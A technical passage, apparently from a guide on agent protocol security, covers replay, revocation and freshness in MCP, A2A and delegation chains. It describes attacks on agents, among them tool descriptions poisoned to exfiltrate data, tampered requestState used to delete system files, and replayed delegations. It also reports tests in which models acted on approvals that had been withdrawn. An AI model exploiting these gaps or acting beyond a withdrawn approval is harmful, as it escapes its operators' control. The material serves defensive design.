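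1. At 9:00 the harness asks for the price, with a nonce. The shop signs its reply together with a digest of the request: €195, price list 318, observed at 8:59, signed at 9:00. The harness stores the reply outside the context.
2. The model recommends the purchase, and a manager approves it at 14:00.
3. The stored price is now five hours old, so the harness asks again with a new nonce. The reply gives €198, price list 321, observed at 13:59.
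4. Twenty seconds later the harness sends a signed order for 20 monitors, with an idempotency key, a deadline of 14:05 and the condition that the price is no higher than €198.
5. The shop looks up the key, checks the deadline and the condition, and records the sale for €3,960, all in one transaction.

The condition uses the quoted price because the shop could see from a condition of €210 how much more it could charge. The shop has to look up the key before it checks the condition. Otherwise, if its confirmation got lost and the price then rose to €205, a retry would fail the condition, and the agent would wrongly conclude that it hadn't bought the monitors.

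| What goes wrong | What reveals it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| At 14:00 the gateway delivers the 9:00 reply again | The old nonce | The harness rejects the reply |
| The shop's price feed stopped at 6:00, but the shop signs a new reply | The time of observation, eight hours earlier | The harness refuses to buy at that price |
| The gateway sends the query to a server that still uses price list 312 | A version number lower than 318 | The harness rejects the reply |
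| The gateway returns the price of the cheaper M24 | The digest of the request | The harness rejects the reply |
| The gateway holds the second reply for 12 minutes | The time of observation, 13 minutes earlier | The harness asks again |
| After the approval, the model tries to pay using the price in its summary | The stored quote, five hours old | The harness fetches a new price first |
| The price rises to €240 ten seconds after the second reply | The condition in the order | The shop refuses, and the agent reports that the price is above its limit |
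| The gateway holds the order for an hour | The deadline | The shop refuses the order |

If the shop doesn't accept conditions on an order, the price can still change in the twenty seconds between the second reply and the order. A signed offer to sell at €198 until 14:10 would solve this, because the shop would have to honour that price even if its list price changed. Sellers can make such offers for prices and seats because they control them, but a service that issues vulnerability reports can't promise that nobody will find a flaw in the next ten minutes.

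A separate payment company creates another gap, because the shop's transaction covers its price list and stock but not the customer's bank account. The shop can reserve the monitors, request the payment and release them if the payment fails, but the two companies' records will disagree for a few seconds.

The shop also checks the condition only against its own records. If its warehouse system is wrong, it may sell 20 monitors it doesn't have. If the delivery time changes from one week to eight while the price stays at €198, the order still goes through, because the harness didn't include delivery time in the condition.

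## How can an old delegation or approval be used again?

Unlike a tool result, which gives an agent information, a delegation or an approval lets it act. Suppose a company's planning agent signs the message "order 20 monitors" and sends it to a purchasing agent. Anyone who keeps a copy, including the purchasing agent, could misuse it in four ways, and a different check stops each one.

| Misuse | Example | What stops it |
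|---|---|---|
| Repeating a task | The purchasing agent receives the message again that afternoon and orders another 20 monitors. | A task and step identifier, which the agent compares with those it has already accepted |
| Using authority after the task has ended | The monitors have arrived, but a month later the purchasing agent shows a supplier the same message to buy 20 more. | An expiry time |
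| Presenting it to another recipient | The purchasing agent forwards the message to the Madrid office's agent, which also places an order. | The name of the intended recipient |
| Acting on withdrawn authority | The company cancels the purchase at noon, and the purchasing agent places the order at one o'clock. | A revocation check, in which the receiver finds out whether anyone has withdrawn the authority |

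The planner can sign the first three fields in advance, but not the result of a revocation check, because someone may withdraw the order after the planner signs it. The receiver has to get that result from outside the message.

### One execution per task and step

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that different people or companies run without a central coordinator. In the paper's hop-by-hop setting, a user sends a task to one agent, which does the part it can and delegates the rest to another. Each later agent does the same until one decides that nothing is left to do and returns the result to the user.

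Suppose agent A extracts the text of a report and delegates the translation to agent B, which delegates the layout to agent C. In the protocol that Laws and colleagues propose, every agent forwards all the earlier signed messages so that an auditor can reconstruct who did what. C therefore holds A's message to B. If C sends that message back to B, its signature and hashes are still valid, and without a further check B translates the report again.

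Each message contains a task identifier, a step number, a timestamp, the user's deadline, the names of the sender and recipient, the work done and the work remaining. It also lists the agents the user allows and includes a hash of the previous message. The recipient makes five checks:

1. It verifies the sender's signature or, for more protection, every signature and hash in the chain.
2. It checks that the message names the right sender and recipient, and that the user allows both.
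3. It verifies the user's original request and checks that nobody has since changed the task identifier, the deadline or the list of allowed agents.
4. It checks that the deadline hasn't passed, that the timestamp is close to the current time, and that the step number matches the message's place in the chain.
5. It looks up the task identifier and step number in its own record. If it finds the pair, it rejects the message. Otherwise it adds the pair.

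The record needs the step number because one agent may handle several steps of a task. If B recorded only the task identifier, it would refuse the report when C legitimately sent it back for correction.

An honest agent therefore executes each task-and-step pair at most once. B can delete a pair after the deadline, since any copy that arrives later fails the fourth check. If the deadline is three days away, B has to keep the pair for three days, even through a restart. After that, B's clock must not move back past the deadline.

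Laws and colleagues support this with a proof sketch but didn't test it. They ran 13 attacks, such as returning false answers and extracting other agents' memories, and none of them was a replay. Their auditor's 98% success rate in identifying the attacker therefore isn't evidence about replay. The closest attack passes a task in circles, but every pass is a new message with a new step number, so the record wouldn't stop it.

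The paper also describes an extension in which agents work on parts of a task in parallel. The extension replaces step numbers with references to earlier messages. Because the step number is one of the two values the record depends on, an implementer would need another identifier for each part of the task.

### Two delegations for the same step

Each agent's record limits only that agent's actions, not the group's. Suppose A is malicious and signs two different messages for step 1, one to B and one to D. Neither recipient has that pair in its record, so both do the work.

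The two messages are evidence against A, because an honest agent signs only one message for each step. If both branches finish, the user receives two results and can give both chains to the auditor. If one branch stops early, the auditor can ask all the allowed agents for the messages they have seen. The protocol can detect conflicting branches, but Laws and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent them. If B and D had each ordered 20 monitors, the company would get the evidence only after buying 40.

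An honest agent could also incriminate itself by signing two different messages for one step. The proof assumes that an agent never loses its record, but an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint might accept the same step again and word the next delegation differently. As with idempotency keys, the harness should keep the record and the signed message outside the checkpoint, and resend that message unchanged.

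### Who may use a delegation, and where

A delegation that gives access to a service needs to name both the agent that may use it and the service that may accept it. If agent A's delegation to agent B names only the ordering service, anyone who steals a copy can place an order there. If it names only B, B can present it to any service that trusts A.

The service also has to check that the agent presenting the message is B, for example by having B sign each request with its own key. Otherwise, naming B in the message doesn't stop a thief from using it.

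When B passes part of its authority to C, the service has to check both the delegation to B and the one to C. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each delegation includes its source, its destination and a hash of the previous delegation. The destination of one must be the source of the next, so C can't attach itself to a chain that ended with somebody else. Such checks aren't yet routine. *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every server along a chain trace the authority back to the person who gave it.

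### A chain of three agents

An agent often holds its authority as a token, a signed permission with an expiry time. Suppose planner A has a token that expires at 17:00. A gives purchasing agent B a token that expires at 13:00, and B gives payment agent C one that expires at 12:00.

A token must not outlast the one it came from. If B had written 18:00 in C's token, a server that looked only at that token would let C make payments for five hours after B had lost its own authority. The server should use the earliest expiry time in the chain:

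end of C's authority = min(17:00, 13:00, 18:00) = 13:00

*AgentCap* (2026) describes a verifier that starts with the last token in a chain and works back to the first. At each step it checks the signature, whether the token stays within its parent's limits, and whether anyone has revoked it. The chain is valid only if every token is valid at that moment, and the verifier never reuses the result of an earlier check.

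Now suppose that C's token does expire at 12:00, and at 10:00 the company discovers that an attacker controls B. The company revokes B's token, which should also end C's authority. Three servers learn of the revocation at different times.

| Server | Token it receives | Expiry | Revocation checks | Accepts the token until, at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering service | B's | 13:00 | Every 5 minutes | 10:05 |
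| Payment service | C's | 12:00 | Every 30 minutes, for the whole chain | 10:30 |
| Delivery service | C's | 12:00 | None | 12:00 |

Each server stops accepting the token when the token expires or at the server's next revocation check, whichever comes first. The revocation takes full effect only when the last server stops accepting the token, which here is two hours after the company acted. If none of the servers checked for revocation, B could use its own token until 13:00.

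The payment service has to check the whole chain because the company revoked B's token, not C's. If the service looked up only C's token, it would find no revocation and would accept payments until 12:00.

Sometimes C should keep part of its authority, such as when another planner has also given it a token for the same kind of work. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) defines the agents that should lose authority as those that no longer have any valid chain back to a trusted source. Revoking everything below B would therefore wrongly stop C. But if C had passed authority to an agent at another company, revoking authority only in the first company's systems would miss that agent.

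Revocations made at the same time also have to be evaluated together. If the company withdraws both of C's tokens at once, a system that processes each withdrawal separately will treat C as still authorised by the other token and revoke nothing. Of 25 tested combinations of workflow and input, 13 had an agent with more than one source of authority and eight had an agent shared between organisations. *VERA* does not specify how quickly a revocation reaches each server.

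### Short tokens or revocation checks

A company can limit this delay by issuing short-lived tokens and refusing to renew any it wants to revoke, as with Kerberos's renewable tickets. Alternatively, it can issue long-lived tokens and have servers check their status.

| Design | Longest delay after revocation | What has to be reachable | Effect of an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute token with renewal | Ten minutes, plus any clock error | The issuer, at each renewal | Work stops when the last token expires |
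| Long token, checked at every use | Almost none, if the status service is up to date | The status service, at every use | Work stops at once if servers refuse unchecked tokens |
| Long token, with status cached for five minutes | Five minutes | The status service, every five minutes | Work stops within five minutes, or revoked tokens stay usable if servers keep relying on the old status |

Renewal suits servers that can't contact a status service. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes it for agents that start sub-agents. The parent agent sends regular signals that keep the sub-agent's credential valid. A server checks the credential with a stored key and its own clock, without a network call.

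Short-lived tokens are harder to maintain in longer delegation chains. With ten-minute tokens, the delegations from A to B and from B to C together need 96 tokens in an eight-hour day. C's token also has to expire no later than B's, so if B takes two minutes to pass on its authority, C's token lasts only eight minutes. If A is still offline when its last token to B expires, both B and C have to stop.

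Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that an agent can make about 6,000 unauthorised calls during a sixty-second revocation delay, or 100 a second. Ten minutes at that rate would allow 60,000. A token should therefore limit how many calls the agent can make or how much money it can spend, as well as how long the token is valid.

An issuer can also send a revocation notice to every server instead of waiting for the servers to ask. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when such a notice is received but not forwarded. Two receivers each had to pass the notice to four gateways that held copies of an agent's permission. Both receivers acknowledged and stored it, but the researchers stopped one from passing it on. That receiver's gateways received 112 of the 225 calls in the test and carried out all 112.

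That share, just under half, follows from how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often revocation fails in practice. But the test shows that an issuer can receive every acknowledgement while half the gateways still accept the revoked permission. The researchers recommend treating a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it refuses the permission and a separate check of the affected files and databases finds no later changes. Copies of a permission should also expire, so a lost notice can't leave them usable indefinitely.

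A short-lived token is probably enough for frequent calls whose effects the agent can undo. Before a payment or another irreversible action, the server should also check whether the token has been revoked.

### Approvals that the agent read earlier

Work that a server has already accepted may continue even when every server refuses a revoked token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a job in a queue and reserves something with a provider. Its owner then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, but a remote worker can still take the job from the queue and turn the reservation into a purchase. In the paper's tests, cancelling the task didn't stop such late actions, but they stopped when the service carrying them out also refused work under the old authority.

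Approvals have a similar problem, because an agent may read one, prepare the action, and act after someone has withdrawn the approval. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 the approval had never covered the action, and in the other five it remained in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, a user of the agent OpenClaw approved a command that ran a script, and the approval still counted after somebody had rewritten the script. Thirteen of the advisories concern a single product, so they don't show how common the problem is.

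Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice that an approval is no longer valid. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, and the owner altered one of these after the agent had started. GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs when it wasn't told about the alteration, and in one when it was. Claude Sonnet 5.5's count fell from 30 to none, and the smaller Gemma 4 31B's from 34 to ten. When the models could look up the status themselves, GPT did so in 34 runs and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet did so in 12 and made 22.

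A notice can't help if the withdrawal comes after the model's last step, so the service that performs the action has to check that the approval is still valid. The conditional write described earlier isn't enough if it checks only the data. In one test, the approval and the support ticket it concerned were on separate services, and the write depended only on the ticket's version number. Withdrawing the approval didn't change the ticket, so the write went through in all 15 runs.

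In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact action, with a nonce and a short expiry time. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same atomic step as the write. If the reservation lasts for τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, the action happens at most τ + 2ε after the approval service issued the reservation. If τ is 10 seconds and ε is 1 second, the limit is 12 seconds. Withdrawing the approval during that time doesn't stop the action unless the services add a way to revoke the reservation.

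An agent may also try the same action by two routes. It might click "Pay" on a web page, lose the connection and then send the payment again through the company's API. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the service uses up the payment's idempotency key when it makes the payment, so a new permission for the other route can't cause a second one.

### Single use on a shared ledger

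A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, with rules for agreeing on the order of its entries. In a common design, an account's owner signs each instruction together with the next number in a sequence, called a nonce. The network stores the next valid number for each account.

Suppose the network expects number 7, and an agent signs a payment with that number. When the network makes the payment, it raises the expected number to 8, so it will reject a copy of the signed payment. If the agent signs two different payments with number 7, the network makes only one of them. A shared ledger can therefore prevent the kind of conflict that the auditor in Laws and colleagues' protocol can only detect.

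*ZK-ACE* (2026), a design for authorising blockchain transactions, includes a proof that nobody can reuse an instruction the network has executed. The proof assumes that the network executes the instruction and updates a stored number in one atomic step, and does not cover crashes that undo only part of that step.

The number works only within one network and for one purpose. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) therefore recommends signing an identifier for the network and its version, which stops someone from replaying a payment on another network where the same key controls an account. The signed data should also include the message's role, so that nobody can present the signature on a payment as a vote.

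The sequence also makes retries simpler. After a timeout, the agent can resend the same signed payment because the network will execute number 7 only once. The agent can read the outcome from the ledger. If it signs the payment again with number 8, it may pay twice. Like other sequence numbers, this one doesn't limit the payment's age, so a delayed payment without an expiry time stays valid until the account uses number 7 for something else.

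An agent can also sign an authorisation and let another party submit it to a program on the blockchain. The submitter's transaction number then goes up, but the agent's may not. The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes replay attacks that reuse a valid authorisation its signer meant for a single use. The defences it lists include strict expiry times and a record on the blockchain of every nonce already used.

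The ledger can enforce single use only for its own entries. A warehouse that ships 20 monitors whenever an agent presents proof of a payment on the ledger needs its own record of the payments it has already shipped monitors for.

Within one company, the shared nonce database described earlier can do the same job, as in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), as long as every action goes through it. The independent agents that Laws and colleagues study have no operator they all trust to run such a database. They could register each step on a blockchain before starting it, but each delegation would then require waiting for the network and usually paying a fee.

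## What freshness does the Model Context Protocol give?

The checks described so far rely on something in the message, such as a nonce, a date or a digest of the request. MCP's standard messages contain none of these. The current revision, published on 28 July 2026, adds two features related to the age of data. Some results now specify how long a client may keep them. A server that needs more information in the middle of a call can also give the client a value, called requestState, to return with the answer. The two small changes listed since that release, one about registering clients and one restoring an optional metadata field, affect neither feature.

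### Requests that stand alone

In the previous revision (November 2025), a client started with a handshake. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server replied with a session identifier, which the client had to send with every later request. The July revision removes the handshake and the session. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires servers to process each request independently, even when several arrive on the same connection.

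The designers wanted to make servers cheaper to run. A busy tool server runs as many identical instances behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among them. With sessions, either all of a client's requests had to reach the same instance, or the instances had to share a session database. Without sessions, any instance can handle any request. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement lists this among the changes developers most requested.

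A server could not tell from a session identifier whether a message was new, because the client sent the same identifier every time. A copied payment call therefore had a valid identifier, but the server could refuse the copy once the session had ended. A self-contained request has no session, so a copy stays usable on every server instance until something else stops it, such as the expiry of the access token sent with it.

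A replay cache fits awkwardly into this design because all instances have to share its record of earlier requests. The protocol doesn't forbid one, and according to the Model Context Protocol's release candidate announcement, an application can still keep its own state, for instance by giving the model a shopping basket's identifier to pass back in later calls. But an operator who wants to reject repeated calls has to bring back the kind of shared storage that the revision made unnecessary.

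Many agents will keep using sessions for a while. The official TypeScript software development kit (SDK) for MCP clients and servers uses the new revision only if the developer selects it, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

### What a request identifier proves

Every Model Context Protocol request has an identifier, and the reply must repeat it. The identifier only has to differ from those of the sender's other pending requests. The working draft of the protocol's next revision keeps this rule. A harness that makes one call at a time could therefore number every call 1, and an old reply numbered 1 would match each of them.

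A developer could use long random identifiers and never repeat one. The exchange would then look like a challenge and response, but the server doesn't sign the identifier, so anyone able to alter the reply could put the new identifier on an old result.

The core protocol doesn't sign any messages. A request consists of a format label, an identifier, a method and its parameters. A successful reply consists of the label, the identifier and the result. The *Overview* also reserves names for metadata, such as the client's name, the logging level and identifiers that trace a request through several systems. None of these fields is a signature, a MAC, a nonce or a timestamp. A server can state its name and version in each result, but the protocol doesn't verify them, and the *Overview* advises developers not to use them for security decisions.

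A hostile gateway that handles unsigned MCP messages in plaintext can forge a new "none found" result, so it doesn't need to replay last month's. Replay becomes the easier attack only when the service signs its results or the developer adds one of the signing layers proposed for MCP. Without a signature, the harness relies on TLS to protect each connection and on every machine between connections to relay messages unaltered.

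The client has to copy the method and the tool's name into HTTP headers so that a gateway can route a request without reading its body. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject a request whose headers and body disagree. This new check prevents a client from showing the gateway one tool's name while calling another, but it doesn't stop a gateway from altering a request by changing both the headers and the body.

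### Lifetimes for six kinds of result

Results from six operations must include two new fields. The first, ttlMs, gives a lifetime in milliseconds, and the second, cacheScope, states who may share a stored copy. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* lists the six:

| Operation | What the client receives |
|---|---|
| server/discover | The protocol versions and features the server supports |
| tools/list | The server's tools, with their descriptions |
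| prompts/list | The prompts the server offers |
| resources/list | The resources the server offers, such as files |
| resources/templates/list | Patterns for the addresses of further resources |
| resources/read | The contents of one resource |

The list doesn't include tools/call, the operation that runs a tool. Agents often get prices, account balances and vulnerability reports through tools/call, and those results have no standard field for their age or lifetime. The harness needs a result's age because the result can go out of date while it stays in the agent's context. Leaving out these fields makes sense if their only purpose is caching, since a client must not answer a second payment call with the stored result of the first.

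A developer can work around this in two ways. The vulnerability service could publish its bulletin as a resource, which would have a lifetime because the agent reads it with resources/read. Or the tool could include the time of observation in its output, because the protocol lets a result have any structure. Either way, the harness needs code that acts on the value.

For the six operations, the client notes the time on its own clock when the result arrives, t_received. It may treat the result as fresh while

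now < t_received + ttlMs

If ttlMs is 300,000 and a tool list arrives at 10:04:00, the client can use it until 10:09:00. The client uses only its own clock for this, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the server's. However, the client counts from when it received the result, which may have been created much earlier. A tool list can therefore be fresh in MCP's sense without meeting the stricter definition, which requires that a message be shown to be recent.

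A lifetime of zero means the client should treat the result as stale immediately, and a client should read a missing or negative value as zero. A positive value is only a hint. The server may change the data before the lifetime ends, and the client may fetch it again early, for example after a tool call fails because the tool no longer exists. A client can also subscribe to change notifications. When one arrives, the client should treat the stored result as stale, even if its lifetime has not ended.

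If fetching again fails, the caching rules let the client keep using the stale result, with no limit on how long. This keeps an agent working through a server failure, but it also lets an attacker who can only block traffic hold the agent on an old tool list indefinitely by interrupting every request for a new one. The Update Framework at least requires a client to detect that it can't update. A harness for MCP should set its own maximum age for cached results and refuse irreversible actions that depend on anything older.

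The second field, cacheScope, is either "public" or "private". Any client, gateway or proxy may store a public result and serve it to any user, even if the original request required a login. A cache may reuse a private result only for requests with the same authorization, so a different access token needs a separate copy. A server that wrongly marks a user's file as public could expose it to other users.

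The original proposal was inconsistent about what a missing cacheScope means. McCaffrey (2026) explained in *TTL for List Results* that the field was required because no default would be safe, but a comment in the proposed code gave "public" as the default. The TypeScript SDK treats a missing scope as private, the more cautious reading.

### A five-minute list that lasts nine minutes

Suppose a company's gateway stores public tool lists for its agents. An attacker has edited the description of a file-reading tool to include an instruction to send data out, and the server's administrator is about to remove that instruction.

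| Time | Event | True age of the list | Lifetime left by the client's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The gateway fetches the list, with a lifetime of five minutes | 0 minutes | The client has no copy yet |
| 10:01 | The administrator removes the instruction | 1 minute | The client has no copy yet |
| 10:04 | A client asks for the list, and the gateway delivers its stored copy unchanged | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
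| 10:09 | The client's copy expires | 9 minutes | None |

The gateway and the client have both followed the rule, and the agent still works from the poisoned description for eight minutes after its removal. The list can be almost ten minutes old if the gateway delivers it just before its own copy expires. Each further cache on the path can add up to another five minutes, so with k caches in a row the limit is

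greatest age = (k + 1) × ttlMs

The formula leaves out travel time and assumes that nobody serves stale results after an error.

Ordinary web caching avoids this addition with the Age header, which gives the cache's estimate of how many seconds have passed since the original server produced or last confirmed the response. In the example, the gateway would send an age of 240 seconds. The client would subtract this from the 300-second lifetime and keep the list for only 60 more seconds, until 10:05.

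MCP's rule does not make this subtraction. A gateway could achieve the same effect by reducing ttlMs to 60,000 before it delivers the list, but MCP's caching rules don't require this. Changing the value would also invalidate any signature that covered the whole result. If the server signed the time it produced the list, the gateway could leave the result unchanged and the client could calculate the list's true age, provided the server's and client's clocks roughly agreed.

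Even after a notification, a client can get an outdated list from the gateway's cache. Suppose the administrator makes the change at 10:04:30 instead, and the server notifies the client but not the gateway. The client discards its copy and asks for the list again. The gateway's copy is still fresh for another thirty seconds, so the gateway returns the old list, and the client treats it as fresh until 10:09:30. To prevent this, either the gateway must receive the notifications too, or the client must be able to bypass the gateway's cache.

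A client can also miss notifications. They arrive over one long-lived connection, and if it breaks, the client can't resume from the last message it saw. After reconnecting, a harness should therefore treat everything it stored before the break as stale. Servers may send empty lines to keep a quiet connection open, but these lines have no number or signature, so a hostile gateway could continue sending them while withholding notifications.

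The server may divide a long list of tools into pages, each with its own lifetime. If the tools change between two requests, the client may see a tool twice, miss one, or combine pages from before and after the change. The caching rules recommend starting again from the first page when a client needs a consistent list, but even then the server may change the list before the client reaches the last page.

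McCaffrey proposed adding lifetimes mainly because many clients and servers have trouble maintaining the long-lived connections that notifications require. Even simple servers whose tools almost never change had to support notifications to keep clients up to date, and clients had no way to determine whether a list tended to change every second or once a day. The proposal puts the lifetime in the message itself rather than in an HTTP header because MCP also runs without HTTP, for instance between two programs on the same computer.

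A faulty or malicious server could set too long a lifetime. The proposal calls this risk minimal because a client can ignore the hint, or fetch again if it suspects a change. That is reasonable when the client has reason to suspect one. In the nine-minute example, however, the old list works normally, so the client has no such reason, and a new request through the same gateway may return the same copy.

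### State that passes through the client

The other feature, requestState, lets a server ask a question in the middle of a call without remembering the call. Suppose an agent wants to delete three files:

1. The harness calls a deletion tool with the names of files a, b and c.
2. The server replies with the question "Delete 3 files?" and a requestState, which records that it has reached the confirmation step. This ends the first request.
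3. The harness shows the question to the user, who agrees.
4. The harness sends the original call again under a new identifier, together with the user's answer and an exact copy of the requestState.
5. Any instance of the server can read the requestState, see that the question has been asked, and delete the files.

*Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind this design, explains why the server doesn't store the state itself. Under the old method, one instance kept a connection open while it waited for the user's answer, which might reach a different instance. The two instances then needed a shared database, which the proposal describes as extremely expensive for a simple tool and a possible single point of failure. Alternatively, the load balancer could send both requests to the same instance, but this distributed the work unevenly and lost the state if that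 instance failed. Roth and McCaffrey expected the vast majority of tools to be simple ones, such as a weather service, that don't need to store anything between requests.

A client that holds the state can change it. The release candidate's example contained a requestState in Base64, which anyone can decode to reveal the step number, 1, and the file names a, b and c. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a possible attack on a server that trusts such a value. A malicious client changes the step to 2 and replaces the three names with the path of a system file. The server treats step 2 as the user's confirmation and deletes that file.

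*Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a page of the final Model Context Protocol specification, tells servers to treat every requestState they receive as attacker-controlled. If the value can affect authorization, access to resources or business logic, the server must protect it with a MAC or authenticated encryption and reject any value that fails the check. A server may omit this protection only when the worst result of tampering is a failed request.

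The TypeScript SDK includes a helper for this. Its mint function encodes the state and adds a MAC, and its verify function checks the state when it returns. The developer has to register verify with the server, which runs it before the tool's code. Without a registered verification function, the tool's code receives the raw string from the client. The table compares the specification with the helper.

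| Protection | Specification | TypeScript helper |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting changes | Required when tampering could do more than make the request fail | A MAC based on SHA-256 |
| Expiry after a short time | Recommended | An optional setting, ttlSeconds |
| Tying the state to the user and the original request | Recommended | An optional setting, bind |
| Keeping the contents secret from the client | Left to the server | None, since the client can decode the state |
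| Accepting the state only once | Left to the server, which must enforce it if the operation needs it | No setting |

A developer who supplies only a key gets protection against tampering, but still has to decide how long the state should stay valid and for which requests.

### Replaying "delete three files"

Suppose the server follows every recommendation. At 10:00 it creates a requestState with a MAC, the user's identity, a digest of the original call and an expiry time of 10:10. The user agrees, and at 10:02 the harness sends the call again. The server deletes the files. At 10:05 another program writes new files under the same three names. At 10:07 a hostile gateway sends a copy of the 10:02 message.

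| Check | Original at 10:02 | Copy at 10:07 | Copy at 10:12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| User | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Digest of the call | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Expiry at 10:10 | Not reached | Not reached | Passed |
| Result | The server deletes the files | The server deletes the new files | The server rejects the message |

The check on the user doesn't stop the gateway from replaying the message, because the copy includes the user's access token. An honest harness could equally have sent the copy, either because it never received the first reply or because it returned to a checkpoint.

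The specification warns that its recommended checks don't guarantee single use. They can't, because an instance that has only the current request can't determine whether another instance has already accepted the same state. To accept a state at most once, the server must keep a record in shared storage, which requestState was designed to avoid. The designers chose to require that storage only for operations that need single use.

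Körbächer recommends adding a nonce to the state for destructive operations and enforcing single use on the server. If the server also stores the outcome, the nonce works as an idempotency key for the confirmed operation. The server can answer an honest retry at 10:12 only if it keeps the record past 10:10 and looks up the nonce before checking the expiry time.

The server creates the requestState before the user answers, so its MAC can't cover the answer. If the user refuses at 10:02, somebody with a copy of the state and the access token can still send the state at 10:03 with the answer "yes". A server that records only completed deletions would accept this, so it should use up the nonce on a refusal too. Even then, the requestState shows only that the server asked the question, and the server has to trust the client to report the user's answer honestly.

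Calls with several questions have a similar weakness. The server creates a new state after each answer, but the old states remain valid until they expire, so a client could return to the first question, give a different answer and continue from there. This may be convenient when a tool is collecting details for a report. But if a tool checks a spending limit in the first step and pays in the third, the server should record which step the call has reached and refuse earlier states.

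The state can also become outdated before anyone replays it. If another program rewrites file b while the user is reading the question, the user's answer applies to contents that no longer exist. The server could put each file's version number in the protected state and delete a file only if its version still matches. This conditional write would also have stopped the copy at 10:07 if the new files had new version numbers.

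A short expiry is a problem when people answer slowly. Roth and McCaffrey note that a reply may take days or months, or never come. If the state expires after ten minutes, a user who returns from lunch has to start again. If it lasts a week, an attacker can replay it for a week. The server can reject the expired state and ask again when the harness makes a new call, which is tolerable for one question but tedious for a long form.

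For such cases, Körbächer describes another option, in which the server stores the pending operation and puts only a reference to it in the requestState. The server can then mark the operation as done, cancel it or change its deadline without changing the value the client holds. Every instance of the server has to be able to reach the stored record. A weather service would have to add shared storage for this. The instances of a file server already have to reach the same files, so keeping a record of each confirmed deletion should add little overhead.

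## What freshness do A2A, HTTP signatures and agent payment protocols give?

Like MCP, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) leaves its ordinary messages unsigned and undated. Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encrypted connections in production, a check of the caller's credentials on every request, and an identifier in every message. The receiving agent may use that identifier to detect repeats but doesn't have to.

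### When an A2A message arrives twice

Suppose a planning agent sends a purchasing agent the message "order 20 monitors". The planner creates the message's identifier, messageId. When the purchasing agent accepts the work, it creates a second identifier, taskId, which the planner can't choose. If the reply containing the taskId gets lost, the planner can't ask for the task's status.

If the planner sends the message again, the purchasing agent may recognise the messageId and return the existing task, or it may start a second task and order another 20 monitors. The specification allows both, since sending a message "MAY be idempotent". It doesn't require the planner to keep the same messageId on a retry, nor does it set how long the purchasing agent must remember one. The planner can therefore use messageId as an idempotency key only if the purchasing agent's operator has promised to treat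 it as one.

The planner could instead list its recent tasks before retrying, but it would have to recognise its order by the content. The purchasing agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history and may leave out any from before the task existed, so the list may not help. As with payments, a request still in transit won't appear in the list.

An attacker who copies a whole request, including a valid access token, gets different results depending on what the message was for:

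| Copied message | State of the task | What the receiving agent does |
|---|---|---|
| "Order 20 monitors", without a taskId | None yet | Starts a new task, unless it remembers the messageId |
| "Add ten more", with a taskId | Still open | May add ten more again |
| "Add ten more", with a taskId | Completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | Returns an error, as the specification requires |
| A cancellation | Already cancelled | Nothing further |

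Closing a task protects it from old follow-up messages without a nonce or clock, but a task that runs for three days doesn't have this protection until it ends.

### Notifications without numbers

For long tasks, a client can register a web address where the other agent posts notifications. The agent must try to deliver each notification at least once and may retry, so duplicates are normal. The specification recommends that clients process notifications idempotently, but it does not give each notification its own identifier.

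A repeated "completed" notice does no harm, but a repeated update that adds to a file is harder to handle. Suppose the purchasing agent sends ten lines of an order report for the client to append to its copy. The acknowledgement gets lost, the agent sends the lines again, and the client's report lists them twice. The update has no sequence number, so the client can't tell a duplicate from a new update with the same text. It can avoid the problem by fetching the whole task after each notification instead of appending the update.

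Separate posts can also arrive out of order, such as when a delayed "input required" arrives after "completed". The specification guarantees order only for streams, where the client keeps a connection open. A status can include the time the agent recorded it, but this field is optional, even though agents must sort their task lists by it.

The agent authenticates each notification with credentials that the client supplied in advance, such as a fixed token. The token shows that the sender knows the secret, but not that the notification is new. Anyone who finds the token in a log can write new notifications instead of replaying old ones. The specification recommends a different token for each registration, which limits the damage to one task. In one passage it also requires clients to check that the taskId belongs to a task they expect, but in another it only recommends this check.

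### A withdrawn Agent Card still verifies

Before working with another agent, a client reads its Agent Card, a file that describes the agent's skills, its address and how to log in. The publisher may sign the card, and clients should verify at least one signature before trusting the card. Agent Card signatures are the only signatures that A2A itself defines.

The signature on an A2A agent card has no expiry date. Its protected header must name the algorithm and the key, and may give an address for fetching the key. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, lists only the protected header, an unprotected header and the signature itself. To verify a card, the client obtains the key, puts the card's contents into a standard form and checks the signature, none of which depends on the current time.

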